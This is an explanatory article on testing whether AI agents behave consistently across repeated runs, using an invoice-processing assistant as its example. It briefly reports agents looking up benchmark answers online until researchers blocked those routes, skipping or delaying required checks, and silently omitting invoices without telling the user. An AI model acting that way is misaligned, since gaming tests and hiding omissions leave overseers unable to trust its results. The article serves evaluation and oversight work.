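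Some tasks have more than two possible results, such as which account to charge. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, uses the share of runs that give the most common answer. If seven of ten runs charge the same account, the agreement score is 0.7. This score also tends to be too high in small samples, because the tester picks the most common answer after seeing the runs. If an assistant chooses between two accounts at random, the score averages 0.62 over ten runs rather than 0.5.

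### Steps and their order

None of these measures uses the trajectory. To compare two lists of actions, Yagubyan and Rabanser and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer list puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

order similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer list

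If one run of the invoice task goes fetch–match–flag–draft and another goes fetch–flag–match–draft, turning one into the other takes two substitutions in four steps, so their similarity is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. With more than two runs, the tester averages the similarity over all pairs.

Rabanser and colleagues also compare how often each action occurs, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P and Q be the shares of each action in the two runs, and M the average of P and Q. Then

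JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the runs have no action in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity score. Both invoice runs use each of the four actions once, so their similarity by this measure is 1. Together, the two scores show that the assistant did the same things in a different order.

Neither score reflects which steps matter. Suppose a third run skips flagging and goes fetch–match–draft. It is one deletion away from the usual run, so its order similarity is 0.75, and its frequency similarity is 0.86. By order similarity, this run is closer to the usual one than the run that does every step, even though it leaves out a check.

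Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, suggest giving late differences more weight, because an agent often explores at the start and should know what it is doing by the end. In one version, an edit at position i in one run and j in the other has a weight of 1 + α(i + j). With α at 0.5, a substitution at step 2 in both runs has a weight of 3, and one at step 7 has a weight of 8. This suits the invoice task only partly. It gives heavy weight to drafting payments, which comes late, but also to writing the report, and it gives less to the search for duplicates, which is the third of seven steps. The bookkeeper would do better to weight each step by the harm a mistake there could do.

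The point of first divergence is the earliest step at which two runs differ, which is step 2 for the two orderings above. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines it by token, so it also picks up changes in wording. For a bookkeeper, comparing the tool calls is enough. A developer can use the measure to decide where to look, for example at an instruction that leaves the second step open. But the position of a difference doesn't show how serious it is, since an early one may be harmless and a late one may be a missing approval. Abichandani and colleagues' recursive semantic divergence also accounts for how differences carry through later steps.

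### Comparing runs with the reference procedure

If an assistant skips the search for duplicates every week, its runs can still match each other perfectly. To detect the omission, the bookkeeper has to compare each run with the reference procedure. Researchers who study business processes call this conformance checking. According to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), it takes a log of what happened and a model of what should have happened, and identifies where the two differ. One can use these differences to compute a run's fitness, meaning how far it conforms to the model.

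*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) applies process mining to AI agents. It converts an agent's records into a standard log of each model call, tool call and handover, with its time and cost, so that ordinary process-mining software can read it. The software can look for skipped or inserted steps and group runs that followed the same sequence. The number of these groups, called variants, is a rough measure of consistency. In the paper's demonstration, four agents ran a simulated coffee shop and produced 371 logs.

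For the bookkeeper, the most useful version is a short list of rules, such as "search the ledger for this invoice before drafting its payment". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines a suitable score:

coverage = required checks that ran in time / all required checks

Suppose an assistant drafts payments for 12 invoices in one run. It does the required search before drafting 10 of the payments, after drafting one, and not at all for the other. Its coverage is 10/12, or 83 percent, because a search done after the draft exists counts as a miss. The bookkeeper should calculate coverage separately for each kind of check, because in a combined figure a hundred easy checks will hide one that the assistant always skips. Coverage also doesn't show whether the assistant searched properly or acted on what it found.

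### Details, time and cost

To compare the details of two calls, Yagubyan treats each detail as a pair, such as "supplier: Berg", and divides the number of pairs that two calls share by the number of different pairs in both:

argument overlap = shared pairs / all different pairs

Suppose one call searches for invoice 1047, supplier Berg, year 2026, and another for invoice 1047, supplier Berg GmbH, year 2026. The calls share two of four distinct field-value pairs, so the overlap is 0.5. Changing one of three details has halved the score, so the tester should first remove differences that the tool ignores, such as capitalization.

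Yagubyan compares calls by their position, so an extra step near the start of one run misaligns every later call, and the overlap may drop to zero even though the remaining calls are identical. Matching the calls through the edit-distance comparison avoids this. Argument overlap can also reveal differences that don't appear in a list of tool names. Raj and colleagues found two runs that called the same personality-test tool with the same four traits, but only one also set an optional scale to "medium".

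The usual measure for time and cost is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Runs of 2, 4 and 6 minutes have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the coefficient is 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues average the coefficient over the resources they measure and convert it to a score with exp(−average), which gives 0.61 here. They include only successful runs, since a run that stops early uses little time or money. When the bookkeeper compares different weeks, she should first divide each week's time and cost by its number of invoices, or a busy week will look like erratic behaviour.

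### Do two reports mean the same thing?

Exact comparison is too strict for text. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) instead uses an entailment model, a small language model that classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers count as equivalent if each follows from the other. For example, "The payment is waiting for approval" and "The payment has not yet been approved and is awaiting a decision" should count as equivalent. When checked against 300 hand-labelled cases, the model was right 92.7 percent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 percent on another.

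Those answers were short, and the method has trouble with longer ones. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives examples of the method separating equivalent answers because one presents the facts in a different order or adds a correct detail. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) reports that two-way entailment made nearly everything look inconsistent. The researchers loosened the rule to require entailment in at least one direction and no contradiction.

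The looser rule could be dangerous for the invoice report because it could treat two statements as equivalent when one omits a mismatch. For example, "Invoices 12, 15 and 19 have mismatches" entails "Invoices 12 and 15 have mismatches". For facts like these, a program should compare the lists of flagged invoices directly. The entailment model is better for explanations, which have no exact list to compare.

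After comparing reports in pairs, a tester needs to summarise the results. Suppose eight of ten reports on the same invoices list no duplicates and two list one. The ten reports form 45 pairs, of which 29 match (28 with no duplicates and one with one duplicate), so the average agreement is 29/45, or 0.64. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) uses averages of this kind and entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Here the entropy is −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or 0.72 bits. It would be 0 if all ten reports matched and 1 if they split evenly between the two answers.

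Raj and colleagues build a general theory on the average over pairs, which statisticians call a U-statistic:

U = average of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of runs

The function k, or kernel, scores the similarity of two outputs from 0 to 1. It can be based on exact match, entailment, another model's judgment or the similarity of two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. What counts as consistent depends on the kernel. For example, embeddings may place "approved" and "not approved" close together because both texts are about the same thing. If the runs are independent, U is an unbiased estimate of the average similarity between the outputs of two new runs.

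With several cases, the variation between them gives a confidence interval for the average. If 16 cases have an average U of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.69 to 0.91. Raj and colleagues also offer a test of whether an assistant is perfectly consistent, but a single pair with a similarity below 1 already proves that it isn't, since no similarity can exceed 1. The test is less useful to the bookkeeper, who wants to know how far from perfect the assistant is.

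### Does a change in the request alter the procedure?

Kernels can also compare two groups of runs, such as ten with the original request and ten with a reworded one. Raj and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = similarity within group 1 + similarity within group 2 − 2 × similarity between the groups

Each term is an average over pairs of runs. If runs within each group have an average similarity of 0.9, but runs from different groups only 0.7, MMD² is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.4, or 0.4, which means the new wording changed what the assistant does. If the similarity between groups is also 0.9, MMD² is zero, and the wording made no detectable difference. MMD² is also zero for an assistant whose runs all have a similarity of 0.5, within and between groups. MMD therefore separates the effect of the wording from ordinary variation, but it doesn't measure how large that variation is.

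MMD requires a kernel with certain mathematical properties, and edit distance doesn't reliably provide one, so Raj and colleagues use a global alignment kernel instead. Edit distance uses only the way of lining up two lists of actions that needs the fewest edits, while this kernel adds up contributions from every possible way and gives more weight to those that need fewer edits.

They use the same kernel to group runs that followed similar strategies. If the assistant matches invoices by order number in half of its runs and by supplier in the other half, it may look erratic overall even though it carries out each strategy the same way every time. Separate scores for each group show the consistency within each strategy. For the bookkeeper, though, an assistant that alternates at random between two good routines is still harder to oversee than one that sticks to a single routine.

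### Noise from the judge

Testers often use a language model to judge whether a run succeeded or whether two reports agree. Any inconsistency in the judge then affects the assistant's score. Suppose an assistant succeeds every time, but the judge wrongly fails 10 percent of its runs at random. Its measured pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, the same as for an assistant that fails 10 percent of its runs under a perfect judge.

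In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan asked two older OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict. Reproducing the majority of all 50 with 95 percent probability took 11 votes. Rewording the instruction changed the majority in a quarter of the cases. The answers were deliberately close in quality, which makes this a hard test. Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first, so some of the changes reflect a preference for one position rather than chance.

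*Reliability without Validity* (2026) separates repeatability from bias in 14 judges. On a set of conversational questions, the small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with an agreement score of 0.992 out of 1. Yet it changed its verdict on 18.9 percent of questions when the two answers swapped places, compared with 3.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Repeating a question with the answers in the same order wouldn't reveal this bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, also concludes that repetition makes a biased score more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

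A tester can measure a judge's noise by having it grade the same saved run several times. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), two judges, based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, grade 52 submissions four times each. The researchers count how often all four gradings agree on the final decision and on each item in the grading scheme. These rates can differ because a pass may depend on many items. If ten items must all pass, and a judge rates each good one correctly 98 percent of the time, it will pass a flawless run only 82 percent of the time. A judge is unnecessary when an ordinary program can check the result, such as whether a ledger search came before a draft.

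### A test for a recurring task

To test the invoice assistant, the bookkeeper or a developer first copies the ledger, the invoices and the assistant's saved notes, then restores all of them before each run. The tools should work on this copy, with no connection to the bank, and return the same result for the same request. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording the model, prompts, tools, memory and their versions for each run, because otherwise nobody can tell what caused a change. The test should use everyday settings. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that testing at temperature zero, as they did, may overestimate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to do well.

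The next step is to choose cases. Most should be ordinary invoices, but the set also needs credit notes, foreign currencies, missing order numbers and a real duplicate. Without a duplicate, the test can show whether the assistant searches for one, but not what it does when it finds one.

The number of runs depends on how precise the answer has to be. Mehta uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin that holds with at least 95 percent confidence, whatever the true rate:

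margin = √(ln 40 / 2n)

When a single test case is run repeatedly, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of error for the measured rate of agreement. The margin is ±0.78 with 3 runs, which is too wide to be useful, ±0.43 with 10 and ±0.30 with 20. A margin of ±0.10 takes 185 runs. The inequality is conservative, and other methods give narrower margins when nearly all runs agree, but ten runs are still too few to distinguish a good assistant from an excellent one.

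More runs of the same cases don't replace more cases. Milletarì and Kundu show that the average success rate over M cases, with n runs each, has the variance

(variance between cases + average variance within a case / n) / M

Running each task more times reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from differences between tasks. In one simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 0.073. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks would have given 0.025, about a third of the correct figure. The table shows several ways to divide 100 runs among tasks, assuming success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

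| Cases | Runs per case | Standard error of the overall average | Hoeffding margin for one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.96 |

Raj and colleagues suggest roughly equal numbers of cases and runs per case as a default, which here means ten cases with ten runs each. The standard errors are valid only if the cases are a random sample of the firm's invoices. If the bookkeeper deliberately picked awkward invoices, she should report them separately.

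After these repeats, the tester rewords the request without changing its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues used five paraphrases of each task. Raj and colleagues also translated requests into another language and back, reordered columns, and changed date formats. Someone should read the new versions, because a paraphrase can subtly change the task. The tester also runs the assistant on new cases, such as invoices from other weeks. Ten invoices need more lookups than five, so the tester should compare the share of required checks completed per invoice rather than full lists of actions.

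Correctness needs a separate score because a consistency score doesn't distinguish consistently right cases from consistently wrong ones. Yagubyan counted a run as correct if it called the necessary tools, used acceptable details and gave a final answer that covered the request. Using both scores sorts cases into four groups, as in Mehta's analysis. Consistently right cases are candidates for less supervision. Inconsistent cases, whether mostly right or mostly wrong, need clearer instructions or a person's attention.

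Finally, the tester repeats everything after any change to the model, instructions, tools or rules, using the same cases. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, compare the two rounds with McNemar's test. Let b be the number of cases that succeeded in every run only after the change, and c the number that did so only before it. The test statistic is

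(b − c)² / (b + c)

If 12 cases improved and 4 got worse, the statistic is 64/16, or 4, just above the usual threshold of 3.84. An exact calculation is safer with so few changed cases, and it gives a 7.7 percent probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, above the usual limit of 5 percent. The researchers also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also counts partial progress, such as a case that goes from one success in three runs to two. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating beforehand how many runs a comparison needs. A tester needs about 82 independent runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60 to 80 percent.

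### Testing for justified departures

This protocol's main weakness is that it can count good judgment as inconsistency. If an assistant holds a payment because the supplier's bank details have changed, it departs from the usual steps and its order similarity falls, while one that drafts the payment as usual gets a perfect score. If a developer selects assistants by that score, the firm will end up with one that drafts payments even when there are signs of fraud.

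The tester can address this by adding cases in pairs, each made of two altered copies of an ordinary invoice. One copy has a change that shouldn't affect how the assistant handles it, such as a longer supplier name. The other has a change that should, such as a new bank account or a flag for procurement review. Before the test, the bookkeeper writes down the acceptable responses to each copy. The tester then compares every run with the responses for its own case, not with the ordinary procedure.

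The tester should report separately how often the assistant follows the procedure when it should and how often it departs from it when it should. With ten runs of each case, an assistant that never adapts might score 10 out of 10 on the long name and 0 out of 10 on the new account. One that stops at anything unfamiliar might score 2 and 10. Averaging each assistant's scores gives 50 and 60 percent, which hides that the two need opposite corrections. The assistant should also depart from the procedure in the same way each time. If it asks about the new account in five runs and silently leaves the invoice out in the other five, it has noticed the problem every time but told the bookkeeper only half the time.

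The test can't cover kinds of exceptions that nobody has foreseen, because someone has to choose the differences in advance. Restoring the data before every run also hides slow drift, since the assistant never sees the results of its earlier exceptions. A separate test can replay ten Fridays in a row, let the assistant keep its notes, and take the ledger offline in the third week. If the assistant still skips the search for duplicates in the fourth week, when the ledger is back, it has made the exception part of its routine.

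## How consistent are today's assistants?

The bookkeeper would learn most from testing her own assistant on her own invoices, but published studies show roughly what to expect. In most of them, an assistant used much the same tools each time, varied more in the order and details of their use, and succeeded at a task in some runs but failed in others. The table lists the main studies, which include the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, Yagubyan and Mehta. It also includes *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), which studies programming tasks, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made of very easy questions.

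| Study | Models | Tasks | Runs of each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | 15, released from early 2024 to mid-2026 | 165 research tasks and 26 customer service tasks | 5, at temperature 0 where adjustable |
| Yagubyan | 6, from 2024 and 2025 | 19 office tasks | 10, at temperature 1 |
| Mehta, questions | 4, from 2024 and 2025 | 200 questions that need a search | 10, at temperature 0.7 |
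| Mehta, programming | 4, from 2025 and 2026 | 50 software bugs | 5, at temperature 0.5 |
| Kelly and colleagues | 18, tested in 2026 | 544 easy questions | At least 4 |

Only Kelly and colleagues tested models that were current in late 2026, and their questions needed no tools. The evidence about how agents carry out tasks comes from older models, the newest of which are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

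### Steps, order and details

Yagubyan's average scores were 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for details, but scores varied between models. GPT-4.1-mini scored highest on both, with 0.92 and 0.81. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.71 for order and used an average of 3.3 different sequences of tools per task in ten runs, while the other five models used 1.6 to 2.2. However, even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, which left few steps to get out of order.

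Rabanser and colleagues used longer tasks, mostly from GAIA, a test that requires web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The others came from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the current results for 15 agents. On average, similarity between runs is 0.84 for how often each action occurs and 0.70 for the order of actions. An invoice assistant with this pattern might search for earlier payments about as often every week, but sometimes only after drafting the payment, when the search no longer counts as a check.

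Programming agents varied far more. In *Confident and Wrong*, the agent typed commands freely instead of choosing from a list of tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 53 steps on average. The similarity between the commands in two runs of the same task ranged from 0.07 for GPT-5 to 0.32 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores aren't comparable with Yagubyan's, since two differently worded commands can do the same thing. Gemini's score was higher partly because it sometimes got stuck and repeated the same few commands.

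Consistency in the number of steps was a poor guide to consistency in the work itself. Of the four models, Claude varied least in its number of steps, by about 18 percent of the mean, but its finished patches (the changes it made to the code) were the least alike. Across all models and tasks, variation in the number of steps had a correlation of only 0.14 with variation in the commands. A bookkeeper whose assistant always finishes in ten minutes therefore can't conclude that it does the task the same way each time.

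Temperature accounts for some of the variation. Mehta repeated 20 of the search questions five times each at different temperatures. At 0.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.7 different paths per question and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.2. At zero, both took only one path per question. Llama 3.1 70B still averaged 2.3 paths at zero, down from 3.3. Lowering the temperature made these models' steps more repeatable and hardly changed their accuracy. This was a small test, and many newer models don't let users set the temperature.

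### Where runs diverge

Four of Yagubyan's tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Similarity fell on these tasks, from 0.72 to 0.52 for details and from 0.89 to 0.79 for the order of tools. Yagubyan concludes that making requests clearer improves consistency more than changing the model.

The data only partly support this conclusion. For the order of tools, the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and the other models was larger than the gap between vague and clear requests. For variation in the details, Yagubyan compares two different statistics. When both are converted to the same scale, vagueness explains roughly 8 percent of that variation and the choice of model explains about as much, although chance alone could produce more than half of the model's share. The practical advice still holds, because the bookkeeper can clarify a request in a minute but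 may not be able to choose the model.

Yagubyan also found that 60 percent of differences between runs began in the first two steps, and suggested a monitor that compares only the first two tool calls with a reference run. But a task with two or three steps has few other places for a difference to begin. Runs of Llama 3.1 70B diverged by the second step on half of Mehta's search questions, compared with only 4 to 6 percent for Claude and GPT-5.

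Early agreement between runs also predicted little about whether the answer was right. Suppose someone has one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, and guesses which is which from how well the runs agreed at the second step. For Mehta's four models, the guess would be right 49 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Monitoring only the first two steps would be especially weak for the invoices, because the search for earlier payments is the third step.

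### Does agreement predict a right answer?

If consistent runs are usually correct, a user could run a task several times to decide what to check. Mehta tested this with questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. The agent could search ten articles, open one, or give its final answer. Mehta counted the different sequences of actions in ten runs of each question and measured how often three runs gave the same answer.

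| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy with 1 or 2 paths | Accuracy with 4 or more paths | Accuracy when three runs agree | Questions on which three runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

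Models answered questions with few paths much more accurately, partly because hard questions lead to both more searching and more mistakes. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the average accuracy of all four models. Among the easy questions, the accuracy gap between those with few and many paths shrank from 45 to 17 percentage points for Gemini, from 33 to 7 for GPT-5 and from 18 to 11 for Llama, and it disappeared for Claude. Because each model's own results count towards the difficulty estimate, the adjustment may also remove some of the real effect.

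Yagubyan found a similar link in the office tasks. When a model's tool sequences for a task were at least 90 percent similar, 90 percent of its runs were correct, compared with 61 percent otherwise. The scoring partly explains this result, because a run that skipped a necessary tool counted as wrong and lowered the similarity. Variation in details had no significant link with errors, but the scoring checked only key details, such as an email's recipient or a meeting's date.

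The last two columns of the table show what happens if a system answers only when three runs agree. For every 100 questions, GPT-5 would answer about 55, with 49 right and 6 or 7 wrong. It would leave the other 45 for a person, though a single run would have got 31 of those right. The filter therefore avoids about 14 errors but adds 31 unnecessary checks and triples the computing needed. Taking a majority vote among three runs instead would have raised accuracy by at most 2 points.

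The filter barely helped for Gemini. Gemini's three runs agreed on the wrong answer for about 17 percent of questions, but only 9 percent had both a wrong majority answer and one or two paths. The runs must therefore sometimes have reached the same wrong answer by different paths. A user has to test the filter on questions with known answers before relying on it.

Agreement between runs was still a better guide to whether the model was right than its stated confidence. Mehta had three of the models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run. If a model had got one of two questions right, using its confidence to guess which one would succeed 48 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 74 percent using agreement between runs. In the invoice task, the extra runs would need to use a copy of the ledger, as in a test.

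### Consistently wrong

Checking whether repeated runs agree cannot catch a mistake that the assistant makes every time. Each model got 5.5 to 10 percent of the search questions consistently wrong, meaning that its ten runs took at most two paths and the majority answer was wrong. Such questions accounted for 61 percent of Claude's errors but only 25 percent of Llama's. Claude was the most accurate and consistent of the four models, but its remaining errors were harder to find by rerunning it.

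Models that worked consistently on hard questions were often wrong. Mehta found 61 cases in which a model took only one or two paths on a hard question, and the majority answer was marked wrong in 52 of them. About 70 percent of the 52 were real mistakes. The rest were marking errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul".

*Confident and Wrong* shows the problem in longer work. Four models each tried to fix 50 bugs in five open-source Python projects, with five runs per bug. Each run started from a fresh copy of the code and could take up to 250 steps. A run succeeded if the model submitted a patch that passed the project's tests.

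| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Bugs with five failed patches | Share of failed runs on those bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

GPT-5 submitted a patch every time but fixed fewer bugs than Gemini, which submitted least often. GPT-5 would have seemed perfectly reliable to someone who checked only whether it submitted a patch. Gemini's failures were often obvious because it submitted nothing.

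An agent that fails to fix the same bug five times may have failed in five different ways. Mehta compared the failed patches and found them far more alike than patches for unrelated bugs. That is a weak test, because any two attempts at the same bug are likely to change the same files. A better comparison is with bugs that a model never fixed and submitted a patch for only some of the time. Those patches were less alike than the consistently failed ones. But even the consistently failed patches shared only a modest part of their text, so the agents probably repeated a misunderstanding more often than the exact code.

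In one example, the correct fix was to remove an automatic conversion of data. In all five runs, Claude instead left the conversion in place and added a warning about it. GPT-5 misunderstood the bug report in the same way. For eight of the 50 bugs, no model produced a correct fix in any run, and GPT-5 and Llama 4 consistently failed on largely the same bugs. A bookkeeper who has a second assistant check the first one's work may therefore find that both misread the same invoice.

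Mehta also tried to prevent these mistakes with extra instructions. Asking the agent to state its understanding of the bug before editing the code changed Claude's success rate from 65.2 to 64.8 percent and GPT-5's from 44.4 to 46.0 percent. When GPT-5 was asked to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0 percent. An agent that has misread a bug report can still follow either instruction, by stating its mistaken understanding or writing a test for the wrong behaviour.

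Another test used ten bugs that Mehta had fixed before the agent started. The right response was to change nothing, but all four models edited the correct code in 60 to 90 percent of runs. GPT-5 did best, leaving the code alone in 40 percent of runs. An invoice assistant with the same tendency might report a mismatch in a week when every invoice is fine, because it has instructions to look for mismatches.

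### Easy questions, asked again and again

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested whether models can answer easy questions every time. Their test, *Humanity's First Exam*, has 544 questions, some with pictures, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

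The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt and solved every group of questions at least some of the time. On a stricter score, requiring success across repeated runs and variations, they averaged 85.8 percent, falling short on about one group in seven. The highest score was 92.4 percent, which Faisal attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest among 12 representative models, including smaller and faster ones, was 18.6 percent.

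Visual tasks accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these tasks than with text. An assistant that reads scanned invoices, for example, could misread an amount and then follow every later step correctly.

The exam makes models look less reliable than they would on a random sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions on which a failure would seem absurd. The strict score also doesn't distinguish repeatable errors from random ones. A model that always gets the same one of the four variations wrong is perfectly repeatable, but it still fails the group.

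### Will more capable models be consistent anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable assistant would be reliable automatically. For success and failure, that must be true eventually. Let A be the average success rate over all runs. The expected number of failures in k runs is k(1 − A), and the probability of at least one failure can't be larger than that. Therefore

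pass^k ≥ 1 − k(1 − A)

This holds even if the runs aren't independent. The table applies it to eight runs and to a year of Fridays.

| Average success rate | Minimum chance that all 8 runs succeed | Minimum chance that all 52 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | No guarantee |
| 99% | 92% | 48% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 94.8% |

An assistant's accuracy strongly guarantees repeated success only when it is near 100 percent, and the more often a task recurs, the closer to 100 percent it has to be. If an assistant succeeds on 90 percent of runs, the chance that all eight runs of a task succeed could be anywhere from 20 to 90 percent, depending on how the failures are distributed.

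Most agents in the Princeton tracker are far from that level. The four most accurate succeed 75 to 80 percent of the time and score 0.81 to 0.87 for outcome consistency. The lowest consistency score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50 percent accuracy. The least accurate agent succeeds only 17 percent of the time but scores 0.80 because it fails so regularly. Outcome consistency can therefore fall as a weak model improves, then rise again as it nears 100 percent accuracy.

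The arithmetic applies only to success and failure, so it does not limit the steps in the same way. In the tracker, the four most accurate agents score 0.63 to 0.78 for consistency in the order of their actions, and the four least accurate score 0.58 to 0.76. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and this score is about 0.26, and it falls to roughly zero without the weakest agent. Among these agents, at least, higher accuracy did not go with repeating the same steps more consistently.

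Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on the customer service tasks and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Besides consistency, overall reliability includes how well an agent copes with rewording and faults and how well it judges its own chances of success. Some of these improved more than consistency did.

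Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a larger model can solve a task in more ways. Yagubyan's results fit this explanation, since GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini each scored slightly higher for order than their larger versions, but the differences were well within the margin of error. Mehta's search questions showed the opposite pattern, as Claude was both the most accurate and the most consistent model. Four models are too few to settle the question.

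Figures quoted from early versions of Rabanser and colleagues' study can be misleading. The original formula for outcome consistency gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, whether the agent had succeeded in one of five runs or four of five. The Princeton researchers have corrected the formula. They also found that agents could look up the answers to the GAIA test, for example on websites that hosted copies of it, and they blocked the routes to the answers that they knew of.

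An average score can also look steady while individual results change. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested agents that use a scientific simulator. The total score varied between reruns with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, although 59 percent of the questions could flip between right and wrong, because the flips largely cancelled out. A company that compares only total scores might miss inconsistency that a user would notice when repeating a task.

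Variation also makes it harder to choose an assistant. When Mehta simulated comparisons based on one run per question, 29 percent of them ranked the four models differently than the full set of ten runs did. The bookkeeper could easily pick the worse of two similar assistants after trying each once.

### From repeated tests to months of work

Nearly all of these studies repeat the same task under the same conditions, usually within a short period. Mehta collected all the programming results in one period in 2026 because providers can change a model without changing its name. This makes the runs comparable, but it leaves out much of what happens when a bookkeeper uses an assistant for a year.

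The closest evidence on how assistants handle changes in a request comes from tests that paraphrase the instructions. In the Princeton tracker, agents kept between 76 and 96 percent of their original accuracy when Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions. They lost less accuracy when tool calls failed or data formats changed, and most kept over 90 percent. These figures measure only whether the agents succeeded, not whether they followed the same steps each time.

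Assistants could be less consistent in real work than in these tests, because a live ledger changes every day and Yagubyan's simulated tools did not. They could also be more consistent, because the agents in these studies started each run without notes from earlier runs, and Yagubyan deliberately kept the instructions short to avoid steering the models towards one method. The results therefore describe what an assistant does when nobody has told it how the task was done last time. An assistant with a written procedure and last week's report might follow the same steps more closely, but it might also copy mistakes from that report.

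The bookkeeper can collect some of the missing evidence herself by recording each month what share of the required checks ran on time. A gradual fall would suggest that exceptions are becoming routine, while a sudden one would be a reason to ask whether the provider has changed the model.

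## What happens to a routine when the model is replaced?

If someone delegates a task to an AI assistant for a year or two, the provider will probably replace the model in that time. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, retires on January 22, 2027. Its replacement will probably do better on average, but it may fail on particular cases that used to work, and the routine depends on those cases.

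### How a better average hides new errors

Suppose the old model handled 90 of 100 test invoices correctly and the new one handles 93.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Old model wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The old model gets 90 of 100 cases right. The new one gets 93 right, fixing seven old errors and making four new ones. Researchers call the new errors negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides the number of negative flips by the number of cases the old model got right, which here gives a negative flip rate of 4/90, or 4.4 percent. This rate can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone, because they are consistent with anywhere from zero to seven negative flips.

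The four flips can do more harm than the ten old errors did. Suppose the bookkeeper had learned which kinds of invoices the old model got wrong and caught all its errors by checking those kinds by hand. If she keeps checking the same kinds after the update, she will catch three of the new model's seven errors and miss the four flips.

Some cases that go from right to wrong when a model is replaced do so by chance. If an assistant has a 90 percent chance of success on every case, running the same model twice on 100 cases will produce about nine that succeed the first time and fail the second (0.9 × 0.1 × 100). A tester should therefore run each case several times with each model.

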